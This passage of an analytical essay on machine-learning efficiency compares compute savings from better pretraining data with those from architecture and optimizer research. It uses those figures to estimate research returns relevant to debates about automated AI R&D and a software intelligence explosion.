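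The exact totals are unreliable. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the 22,000 estimate, notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. When they widen or narrow the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes dominate in every case, though, so that finding is much more reliable.

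The study included no experiments on datasets, so it can't be used to compare these gains with those from data. Its view of data comes from the literature, chiefly DCLM's comparisons, in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. The total excludes data.

### The correction to model size

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with more compute (C) should spend most of it on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. At 10²³ FLOP, the old rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a 29-billion-parameter model on 577 billion tokens.

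Gundlach and colleagues derive the cost of the mistake by putting the old rule's choices into Chinchilla's formula for loss, then asking how little compute would reach the same loss with the right balance. Their formula gives these multipliers:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

This is the largest gain since 2019 that applies to ordinary Transformers, but Patel and Han's experiment excludes it. The gain is zero at their largest budget, and they picked the best model size for every recipe, so even GPT-2's recipe benefited from a discovery made three years later. That choice was sensible for comparing architectures, but it leaves out a real achievement of the period.

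The correction also depended on having more data. In the example at 10²³ FLOP, it requires nearly eight times as much text, and reaching that amount with OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would have taken dozens of passes.

### New optimizers against a well-tuned old one

AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets a separate step size for each parameter. Several newer methods, including Muon and SOAP, instead treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers introducing new optimizers have typically reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW.

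In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the alternatives under equal conditions. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, all from the same mixture. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change improved the result, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest size. They compared the number of tokens each optimizer needed to reach a given loss on C4.

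No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based methods did best, at around 1.3 times AdamW's speed in the smaller models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. These methods can increase the computation in each step by up to 10%, so a 1.1-times speedup measured in tokens could disappear when measured in compute.

The inflated claims came largely from weak baselines. Many papers compared their optimizer with AdamW as set up in the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear up to twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned version of it. Some papers also compared models partway through training, but the ranking can still change after that because the loss curves of different optimizers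 may cross more than once as the learning rate falls toward the end of a run.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains shrink with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the decline to settings that suit small models but not larger ones. The matrix-based optimizers kept their advantage when the learning rate and weight decay were adapted to a model's width and depth. The paper also cites an experiment in which Muon stayed twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, used a version of Muon, so at least one leading team thought the gain survived. But even a lasting twofold gain would be small compared with the gain from six years of better data.

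*Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from Nous Research, claims a larger benefit from a more recent change to the training procedure. For the first 20% to 40% of training, the model reads averages of small groups of neighboring tokens and predicts the next group, then it trains normally. It reached the same loss as an ordinarily trained model in a third to a half of the time, with the same architecture, optimizer and data source. In the largest test, however, it read 2 trillion tokens, while the ordinary model read 1.05 trillion. The method saves compute by using more text, which makes a large supply of good text more valuable.

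### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the Transformer's blocks with many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without more computation per token. In C ≈ 6ND, N counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token.

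Gundlach and colleagues credited the mixture-of-experts design with a constant factor of 2, based on earlier papers. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gain in *Towards Greater Leverage*. At the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, they trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The compute multiplier rose as a power law in the training budget, and it was also higher when a smaller share of experts was active for each token. Experts in a middle range of sizes gave the best results.

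Their fitted formula predicted a multiplier of over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.1% of its experts active. To check this, they trained such a model, with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores with about a seventh of the compute. This is one of the cleanest results for any change to the recipe, because the data were identical and the team made the prediction beforehand.

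The Marin project got a similar result with a larger run. According to Hall (2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), the project's first mixture-of-experts recipe had a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi, its dense recipe, at 10²³ FLOP. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and its loss came within 1% of the value the team had published in advance. The speedup may include gains from changes other than the experts, because it compares two whole recipes.

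The realized speedup, on Google's TPU v4 chips, was only 3.6 times. The theoretical figure of 6.7 counts arithmetic operations, but chips work fastest on large blocks of arithmetic, and a mixture-of-experts model divides the work into many small ones. The ratio of the two figures implies that the new recipe performed useful operations at about 54% of the dense recipe's rate. Marin had seen the same problem in *MoE vs Dense 1b*, an earlier test in which a model with 64 experts per layer clearly beat a dense one trained on the same number of tokens but used the hardware less efficiently, especially when the experts were small. Better software or different chips could narrow this gap. Neither figure accounts for the memory that the extra parameters take up.

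All seven of Patel and Han's recipes are dense, so their figure of 3.7 includes no gain from mixture-of-experts research. Adding a mixture-of-experts recipe at their scale would probably not have captured much of that gain, because the advantage is smaller at 10¹⁹ FLOP than at 10²² or 10²³. Multiplying 3.7 by Marin's realized 3.6 gives about 13, slightly above the data gain. This product only roughly indicates what is missing, since the two figures come from runs 10,000 times apart in compute and improvements rarely multiply in full.

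### The dispute over attribution

Before anyone had run an experiment like Patel and Han's, researchers argued about the question from indirect evidence. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, holds that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. As Ho summarizes his case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

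Ho finds this largely persuasive. His own best guess is that software of all kinds, including later training stages, improves about tenfold a year. Between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released almost six years later, that would be a factor of a million, and the two architectures look far too similar to explain it. Synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could explain more. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. (That figure leaves out the cost of training the teacher.)

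But Ho doubts that data explains everything, because some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. He thinks scale-dependent inventions matter too. They can't explain everything either, since models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. He concludes that both are important and that neither fully accounts for the numbers.

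Excluding the Transformer and the correction to model size, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have yielded a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the small changes in the MIT study and another 2 for tricks that study left out, which multiply to about 9. He counts better data, longer contexts, hardware-specific programming and later training stages separately.

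As a check, he looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open project for training a language model. It matches GPT-2 on DCLM's core tasks for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Programming suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
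| Better data (FineWeb-Edu in place of WebText) | 8 |

Only the hardware factor comes from a separate measurement, a 30% yearly improvement in computation per dollar. He chose the others as plausible values that multiply to 600, so the breakdown shows that his account is consistent with nanochat, but not that the account is correct. In his breakdown, data accounts for 56% of the combined gain from data and learning algorithms on a logarithmic scale, compared with two-thirds in Patel and Han's results.

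A commenter on the essay argued that Byrnes underestimates how much algorithms contribute. The MIT study tested six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others, and the commenter estimated that Muon alone contributes a factor of 2. One of the MIT authors replied that these later methods matter but fall outside the paper's period, which ends in mid-2023.

The commenter is right that the MIT list is incomplete, and the mixture-of-experts results show that it omits a large improvement. The number of published improvements is weaker evidence, since even dozens of them could add up to a modest total. Four of the six tested changes together yielded a factor of 1.33 instead of 3.5, and Muon's factor of 2 shrinks to at most 1.4 against a well-tuned baseline. However, Byrnes's limit of 10 looks too low for the largest runs if mixture-of-experts models alone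 save a factor of 7 there.

### Making large runs possible

The best defense of model research is Patel and Han's point that it made very large runs possible. They explain in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that as models, contexts and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and that much of the research has gone into preventing this. Even in their own small runs, the GPT-3 recipe had sudden spikes when they trained it on The Pile.

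Marin ran into the problem with a 32-billion-parameter model. The team reused the data mixture and most of the recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, according to Marin's account of the run. The team fixed this with QK norm, a change to the architecture that keeps the values used in attention from growing too large. Hall recalls that the model "somehow limped across the finish line". A year later, he described the project's 535-billion-parameter run as almost boring. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* likewise reports that the company's first attempts at larger runs kept failing until it had built a stable foundation.

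A compute multiplier is a poor measure of improvements to training stability. In a small run that would have been stable without QK norm, adding it may save no compute, giving a multiplier of about 1. If a large run fails without QK norm, the old recipe never reaches the target score, so C_old(p)/C_new(p) has no finite value. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot distinguish between these cases.

Other work makes training more affordable without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes exactly the same attention while moving less data in memory, and Byrnes cites training set-ups that it made three times as fast. Gains like this are easy to count twice because, from outside, they can look like growth in compute. If a company adds chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, restoring it to 60% is hard and valuable work, but outsiders see only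 the added compute. The commenter's figures are consistent with this. Published large runs used between 38% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2022 to 2025, with no steady rise, although the clusters grew from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands.

This defense also applies to data research. Large runs needed much bigger datasets than OpenWebText too, and Patel and Han's experiment does not account for either advance.

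### Which gained more, and at what scale

The available measurements depend heavily on the size of the run.

| Improvement | Training compute (FLOP) | Measure | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb | 10¹⁹ | Ten OLMES tests | 12.0 |
| Recipe: GPT-2 to OLMo 2 | 10¹⁹ | Ten OLMES tests | 3.7 |
| Data: RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline | 6 × 10²¹ | 22 core tasks | Nearly 6 |
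| Data: RefinedWeb's pool to BETR's selection | Up to 6 × 10²² | Ten targeted tests | 5.8–7.3 |
| Recipe: Ant Group's dense to mixture-of-experts model | Up to 4 × 10²² | Loss and benchmarks | Over 7 |
| Recipe: Marin's dense to mixture-of-experts model | 10²³ | Probably loss | 6.7 in theory, 3.6 realized |

In small training runs scored on question-answering tests, data curation has clearly yielded more than architecture and optimizer research. Around 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, the largest measured gains from the two are about the same size. The data gains at that scale are measured against text that developers had already cleaned with rules, so they leave out some of the earlier progress. They are also measured on benchmarks, and BETR selected its text to suit those benchmarks, while the architecture and optimizer gains also appear in loss.

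Patel and Han suggest repeating their experiment with more compute. The smallest useful version would train a dense and a mixture-of-experts recipe on both an old and a new dataset, using about 10²² FLOP per run. Based on DCLM's figures for a run of that size, the four runs would take roughly 29,000 H100-hours in total, excluding tuning and repeat runs.

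## How much research effort did the gains cost, and which work returned more?

In Patel and Han's small runs, better data gave a 12.0-fold saving and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. Comparing the returns means dividing each gain by the research effort behind it. If data research had used fifty times as many people and experiments, it would have returned less per unit of effort despite its larger gain. Much less public information is available about effort than about results.

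### The returns parameter

Researchers who model AI progress often summarize the return on research in one number, r:

r = ln(efficiency gain) / ln(growth in cumulative effort).

Cumulative effort is the total work people have put into a problem so far, measured in person-years, for example. If a field has used 100 person-years, another 100 will double its cumulative effort and multiply efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and rises by 41% if r is 0.5.

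The formula allows for diminishing returns, because each doubling of efficiency takes more new work than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated web text, which was one of the easiest gains available and which researchers can't discover again.

In models where AI systems take over the research on AI software, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Suppose the hardware is fixed, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on it. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 71% as long as the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence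 Explosion?* (2025) calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

That dividing line depends on assumptions that may not hold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies the return on research by two further factors. One is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and there is almost no evidence on it. If a more capable model adds little to research effort, even a high r will not sustain the loop.

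*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, although the efficiency of running finished models may have different returns. The number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed set of chips depends on running efficiency. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset that cuts training compute by a factor of 12 lets a model 3.5 times smaller reach the same score, so running the model takes 3.5 times less compute. The gain in running efficiency is the square root of the gain in training efficiency, so an r based on running efficiency would be half as large.

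Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, as Anson Ho notes at Epoch AI, and they depend heavily on how fast software is improving. Forethought's 2025 analysis estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year, and measured effort by the number of researchers. With the same growth in researchers, Patel and Han's combined gain of 1.57 times a year would give an r a third as large as Forethought's (ln 1.57 / ln 4 = 0.33), while Ho's guess of tenfold a year would give one 1.7 times as large as Forethought's. Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for this purpose because it leaves out later training stages and mixture-of-experts models.

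### Public figures on effort

Author counts are easy to collect, but they show no trend and are a poor measure of effort, because an author may have spent two weeks or two years on a project. Two people made OpenWebText, eight wrote the FineWeb paper, and 59 people from 23 institutions wrote the DCLM paper. The Nemotron-CC paper has nine authors and the Atlantic-CC paper has one.

Experiments are a better guide to research effort. Penedo and colleagues estimate that FineWeb's more than 70 test models took 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 1,100 hours each. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments for DCLM, in set-ups that take between 26 and 7,300 H100-hours per run, so the total could be anywhere from 11,000 to 3 million hours. If the average run was as large as the 1.4-billion-parameter set-up, the total was about 100,000 hours, close to FineWeb's.

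Marin now uses more runs than that to answer a single question. Its pipeline, Datakit, combines other people's open datasets into one training mixture. As Held describes it, Datakit starts with 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. It first converts the datasets to a common format and deduplicates across them, which removes 2.13 trillion tokens. An embedding model then sorts the documents into 40 topics without human labels, and a trained scorer puts each document in one of five quality bands. The thresholds for these bands differ between code, prose and mathematics because a single scale would compare different kinds of text.

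To decide how often to sample each of the resulting 200 groups, Marin trained just over 1,000 small models and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the sampling weights. That is about twice as many runs as FineWeb and DCLM's baselines combined, but only about five for each weight the regression estimates.

Datakit also shows why one project's budget is a poor measure of cumulative effort. Most of its tokens come from a few organizations, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, which had already done much of the extraction and filtering. Marin's thousand runs added to that work. The project records where each dataset came from, usually including the exact version, and downloads it from its makers rather than republishing it. If the makers withdraw some documents, as Hugging Face does with its code dataset when programmers opt out, later users of Datakit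 will get a slightly different mixture.

A rough calculation suggests that the computation used for data experiments has grown very quickly. The three models in The Pile's main comparison took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. FineWeb's 80,000 chip-hours correspond to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, over 400 times as much, if its chips worked as fast as those in DCLM's set-ups. Two projects can't represent a whole field. Computation also became cheaper between them, so spending in dollars rose by less.

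Individual studies of model recipes are now of similar size. Ant Group trained more than 300 models for its mixture-of-experts research, and training the two models in its final check took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a third of FineWeb's estimated total. But these figures describe recent projects, and estimating r requires the growth in effort since 2019. Recipe research was already well established in 2019. The Google paper that introduced C4 mainly compared training methods, and its dataset tests were one part among many.

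### Dividing the gains by effort

If cumulative effort grew by the same factor in both fields, data's r is ln 12.0 / ln 3.7 = 1.9 times that of model recipes, whatever that factor was. In either field, r is above 1 only if efficiency grew by a larger factor than effort did. So r is above 1 for data research if its cumulative effort grew less than twelvefold from 2019 to 2025, and for recipe research if its effort grew less than 3.7-fold.

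| Growth in cumulative effort, 2019–2025 | r for data | r for model recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.79 | 0.94 |
| 10-fold | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 30-fold | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 80-fold | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 400-fold | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Recipe effort and data effort probably did not grow equally. If recipe effort grew tenfold, its r would be 0.57. For data to have the same r, its cumulative effort must have grown about 79-fold (12.0^(1/0.57)). Over the six years, recipe effort would then have grown by 47% a year and data effort by 107%.

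A 79-fold increase in research effort seems quite plausible. A field that starts with very little can grow by a large factor and still be small, and few people were studying pretraining data in 2019, when the usual baseline was an imitation of OpenAI's unreleased dataset. From The Pile to FineWeb, experiment compute grew by a factor several times larger than 79 in less than four years. But if effort means people, as in Forethought's analysis, it probably grew more slowly than compute, and data's r would be higher.

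The 79-fold figure is uncertain. Moving the two gains to opposite ends of their one-standard-deviation ranges gives a figure from about 29-fold to 430-fold. Using the Shapley split of the combined gain raises the figure to about 340-fold. It would be lower for larger runs, because mixture-of-experts models add a large gain to the recipe side at that scale.

Data research and recipe research could have the same r even if one achieved much more per person-year. Suppose, with invented numbers of person-years, that recipe research had used 1,000 by 2019 and 10,000 by 2025, while data research went from 50 to 3,950. Recipe effort grew tenfold and data effort 79-fold, so both have an r of 0.57. But the recipe researchers put in 9,000 person-years for 1.9 doublings of efficiency, and the data researchers put in 3,900 for 3.6 doublings, which is more than four times as much per person-year. The real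 pattern is probably similar. Data research looks like the better investment of the past six years largely because it had been neglected, and that advantage shrinks as past effort accumulates.

The dataset record also fits badly with a single constant r. The rule-based datasets up to FineWeb improved on OpenWebText by a factor of perhaps 1.6, and trained classifiers then added a further factor of 7 or 8 within about a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes deduplication as an easy gain, and it may have been, but a larger gain followed. An r calculated in 2023 would have greatly underestimated the gains of 2024, and one calculated from 2024 alone would be very high.

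### Counting the compute spent on curation

A better activation function can be used in the next model without extra compute, but a better dataset has to be produced first, and compute multipliers usually leave out the compute this takes. The omission hardly matters for classifiers, but rewriting takes much more compute because a language model has to process every page.

Generating Nemotron-CC's synthetic text took an estimated 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as all of FineWeb's test models. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to write 1.87 trillion tokens, which took 2 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.87 × 10¹²), or about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. The model read the 403 billion low-quality source tokens once and the 451 billion high-quality ones five times, once for each instruction. That comes to 2.66 trillion tokens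 and another 6.4 × 10²² FLOP.

This leaves out the instructions and the output that the team deleted. But it probably includes some tokens that the model did not have to write, because they were copied from the source passages into the question-and-answer text.

Nvidia's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If that run had to pay for all the rewriting, the cost would add 15% to its compute. Dividing a dataset's compute multiplier by 1.15 then gives the net saving. In general, if curation costs K and n equal training runs share the dataset, the net multiplier is

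M_net = M / (1 + K / (n × C_new)),

where C_new is the compute of one run on the new dataset.

| Runs that share the rewritten text | Rewriting as a share of each run's compute | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 15 trillion tokens | 15% | 1.15 |
| Three runs of 15 trillion tokens | 5% | 1.05 |
| Ten runs of 15 trillion tokens | 1.5% | 1.02 |
| One run of 1 trillion tokens | 227% | 3.3 |

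All the runs in the table use an 8-billion-parameter model. The last row is somewhat unfair, because a run that short needs only part of the rewritten text. But the same problem affects a result from the open-sci-ref comparison, where the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC had a multiplier of about 5 over DCLM-Baseline. That test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP. Producing the question-and-answer text in the high-quality part took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice as much as the training run. Counting all of that compute against the one model would lower the multiplier from 5 to about 1.5, while dividing it among ten such models would give about 4.1.

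Developers reuse open datasets. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* lists several model families, including Apertus, SmolLM and Salamandra, that were trained on FineWeb and its descendants, and notes that Nemotron 3 is the third generation of Nvidia models trained on Nemotron-CC. A company that keeps its dataset private can spread the research effort over only its own models, although a large company may train many of them.

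The essay's advice to spend 80% of compute on data comes from a break-even formula. If better data cuts training compute by a factor of m, a developer can spend up to

1 − 1/m

of the original budget on data without exceeding it. A multiplier of 2 allows 50%, and the essay's range of 6 to 9 allows 83% to 89%. The arithmetic is right, but a developer at the break-even point has gained nothing from the work, so the formula gives a ceiling and not a target. The multipliers in that range also compare new data with weak baselines. Anyone starting a project now can download a well-curated dataset, so the relevant multiplier is the further improvement over that. An improvement of 1.5 times, such as FLUX reported over DCLM's pipeline, would justify spending at most a third of the budget.

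Some developers already use a lot of compute to produce data. According to the same essay, the American company Arcee AI used more than a million GPU-hours to write over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models, running as many as 2,048 H100 chips for about a month. That is over 12 times the GPU-hours used for FineWeb's test models. The project behind SYNTH, a 75-billion-token dataset that language models wrote from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, used about 95% of its compute on data and 5% on training.

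r is harder to measure for recent work because the reported compute mixes research with production. FineWeb's GPU-hours went almost entirely into finding out which filters work, which is research, while Arcee's million hours went mostly into production. Counting Arcee's production hours as research would make the returns look much worse, but excluding them would understate the compute the dataset required.

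### Data research by AI systems

An r estimated from human researchers is useful for forecasting only if AI researchers would get similar returns. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks data curation suits AI researchers well. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he describes the improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb as algorithmic progress "that you can study with some GPUs". He argues that it came mostly from learning which datasets work and from tedious work on filters, and hardly at all from paying experts to write new text. An AI system could propose a filter, train a small model on the filtered data and check the score. Researchers can also see partial success in machine learning, whereas in many mathematical problems it can be hard to tell whether a proof is close.

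The history of the datasets mostly supports him. FineWeb's team found its last three filters with a systematic search that needs little insight once someone has thought of it. Marin's regression already automates the choice of a mixture. The tests can also be very small, since DCLM's 26-GPU-hour runs predicted the results of much larger ones fairly well. A representative large training run uses 5 million GPU-hours, enough for about 190,000 such tests.

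Greenblatt also expects improvements to stack, but the evidence for this is less favorable. Patel and Han's two gains together saved far less than the product of their separate savings, and the small architectural changes in the MIT study combined even less well. A system that tested thousands of ideas separately and added up the gains would greatly overestimate its progress.

Small tests also favor strict filters and text that resembles the benchmarks. AI researchers who ran 190,000 small experiments could become very good at curating data for small models, but deciding what to do in the largest run is a different problem. Greenblatt himself considers judgments about large experiments the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few attempts. The same 5 million GPU-hours would cover only about 680 runs in DCLM's largest set-up, each still tens of thousands of times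 smaller than a leading pretraining run. Formulas such as BETR's could help predict what works in larger runs, but someone has to check them at scale.

Experiments could settle this question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. DCLM would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give AI agents the fixed training code and a budget of 100 runs, then 1,000, then 10,000, and measure the compute multiplier of the best dataset at each budget, using tests the agents had not seen. The slope of the multiplier against the number of runs would give a direct estimate of r, at least for small models and with effort measured in experiments. The same agents could then work on the model recipe with the data fixed.

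### If training compute stops growing

Most estimates of r come from years in which companies were also training ever larger models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that such estimates may credit research with gains that growing compute produced or made possible. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would grow much more slowly than software, so an architecture that helps only in larger training runs would contribute less. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which could be enough to prevent an explosion.

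Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is probably much smaller. He defines r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which is equivalent when both grow steadily. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should train with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the corrected gain is 2.5 times. With the same research inputs, r falls by about a quarter.

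The correction is small because the company compares methods only a year apart, and compute grew threefold in that year. Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months, which would shrink the correction further. It would be much larger if today's methods were compared with those of 2017 at today's scale, as some studies of the Transformer do. He is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

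The twelvefold data gain needs no such correction, because Patel and Han gave every dataset the same compute budgets. Ho argues that if much of software progress comes from a few architectures that need growing compute, freezing compute would be a serious bottleneck, but it may restrict progress from better data less. He adds that data improvements could also depend on scale.

The compute saved by strict filtering does depend on scale, but unlike the savings from architectures, it is greatest in small runs. If compute stopped growing, that saving would at least stop shrinking. But the largest runs would still use around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the saving may already be gone at that scale. Patel and Han measured their gain with 50 million times less compute. Data research may therefore avoid the bottleneck Ho describes and still yield much smaller gains than small experiments suggest.

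### How far a finite web can take it

The gains from selecting within a fixed body of text have an upper limit, which the power law behind r does not include. If 90% of the tokens in the best current dataset were useless, a perfect filter would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10, which is less than the gain of the past six years, and better selection could then add nothing more. The filter would also leave only about 100 billion of Ultra-FineWeb's trillion tokens, too few for any large run. Real tokens vary in usefulness, so the true limit is hard to calculate, but r for selection alone must eventually fall toward zero.

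Patel and Han see the main threat to further progress from data as the limited supply of text: there is only one internet, and researchers can improve its text only so far. Further progress may then depend on synthetic text, and they say they have no active reason to expect synthetic text to fail.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes a related limit, the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best material that people could write or that developers could derive from existing human work. Filtering removes text far below that ceiling and rewriting produces more text near it, but neither takes data above it. To exceed it, AI systems would have to produce better material than any they had learned from, for example by thinking for a long time about a hard problem and training on the result. That is possible because checking an answer is often easier than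 finding it, but it takes more compute than selecting a good web page.

Forethought expects this to slow progress without changing whether it accelerates. If every improvement above the ceiling takes 50% more effort than it otherwise would, the curve shifts but r stays the same. This holds only if the extra difficulty is constant. If difficulty grows faster from one step to the next above the ceiling than it did below, r falls as well. The history of web datasets is not evidence either way, because all of it took place below the ceiling.

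## How do unpublished laboratory recipes bias the comparison?

Leading laboratories train on data they don't release and use some methods they don't describe, so public datasets and recipes may be a poor guide to their progress. A constant gap would matter little. If models always needed three times as much compute on the best open data as on the best private data, both kinds of data would improve at the same yearly rate. The rate measured on open data differs from the private rate only if the gap has widened or narrowed since 2019.

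### What laboratories disclose

Model reports often describe the architecture in enough detail for another team to rebuild it, but only outline the data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) explains a 400-billion-parameter model with nearly 40 equations and covers its data in a few paragraphs. DatologyAI, the company behind BeyondWeb, curated all the data. The synthetic part included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages and 0.8 trillion tokens of code. The report omits the rewriting instructions and the shares of web text, code and science in the mixture.

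Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 report on the company's first reasoning model, is more open. It gives the token count for each broad type of source and the average number of passes over each. Code made up 54.6% of the 30 trillion training tokens. General web text, the main focus of the open datasets, made up only 14.9%, although the report counts science and mathematics pages separately. But the company withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

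Part of this imbalance is probably technical, because people need a model's architecture to run it but don't need to know what it was trained on. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-cost open model, points out that even public models often come without their full recipe and data, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the training with one choice changed.

Secrecy has also increased. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Scores varied widely, however. IBM scored 95, while the least open group averaged about 15, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

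Public recipes probably lag behind private ones less than public datasets lag behind private datasets. Microsoft AI built its architecture largely from parts that Google, Nvidia, DeepSeek and others had already published. A model's weights reveal less about its optimizer and training objective than about its architecture, so labs can more easily hide advances in those two areas.

### A gap in level and a gap in slope

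Let K be the private lead in data for a given year, meaning the compute a model needs on the best open dataset divided by the compute it needs on the best private one. The private gain from 2019 to 2025 is then

private gain = open gain × K₂₀₂₅ / K₂₀₁₉.

The open gain that Patel and Han measured was 12.0. The table combines it with three invented pairs of leads.

| Case | K in 2019 | K in 2025 | Private gain over six years | Private gain per year |
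|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead stays constant | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1.51 |
| Open data catches up | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.26 |
| Open data falls behind | 1 | 5 | 60 | 1.98 |

All three cases fit the same public record. If open data caught up, private data research gained about as much as public recipe research, which saved a factor of 3.7. If open data fell behind, private research gained 16 times as much. Assuming cumulative effort grew tenfold, the returns parameter r would be 0.60 if open data caught up and 1.78 if it fell behind. The threshold for accelerating progress lies between these two values.

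Laboratories have a private lead in recipes as well as in data. The ratio of data gains to recipe gains is the same in public and private work only if both leads changed by the same factor.

A large private lead in 2019 seems unlikely, because Patel and Han's series starts from an imitation of GPT-2's training text and from GPT-2's own recipe. Some companies may have had better text, but Google's C4 wasn't clearly better than pages chosen by Reddit votes. K can't fall far below 1, because laboratories can use the open datasets themselves. If K was near 1 in 2019 and at least 1 in 2025, the best private data improved by a factor of about 12 or more on these tests.

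### Catching up with Gopher

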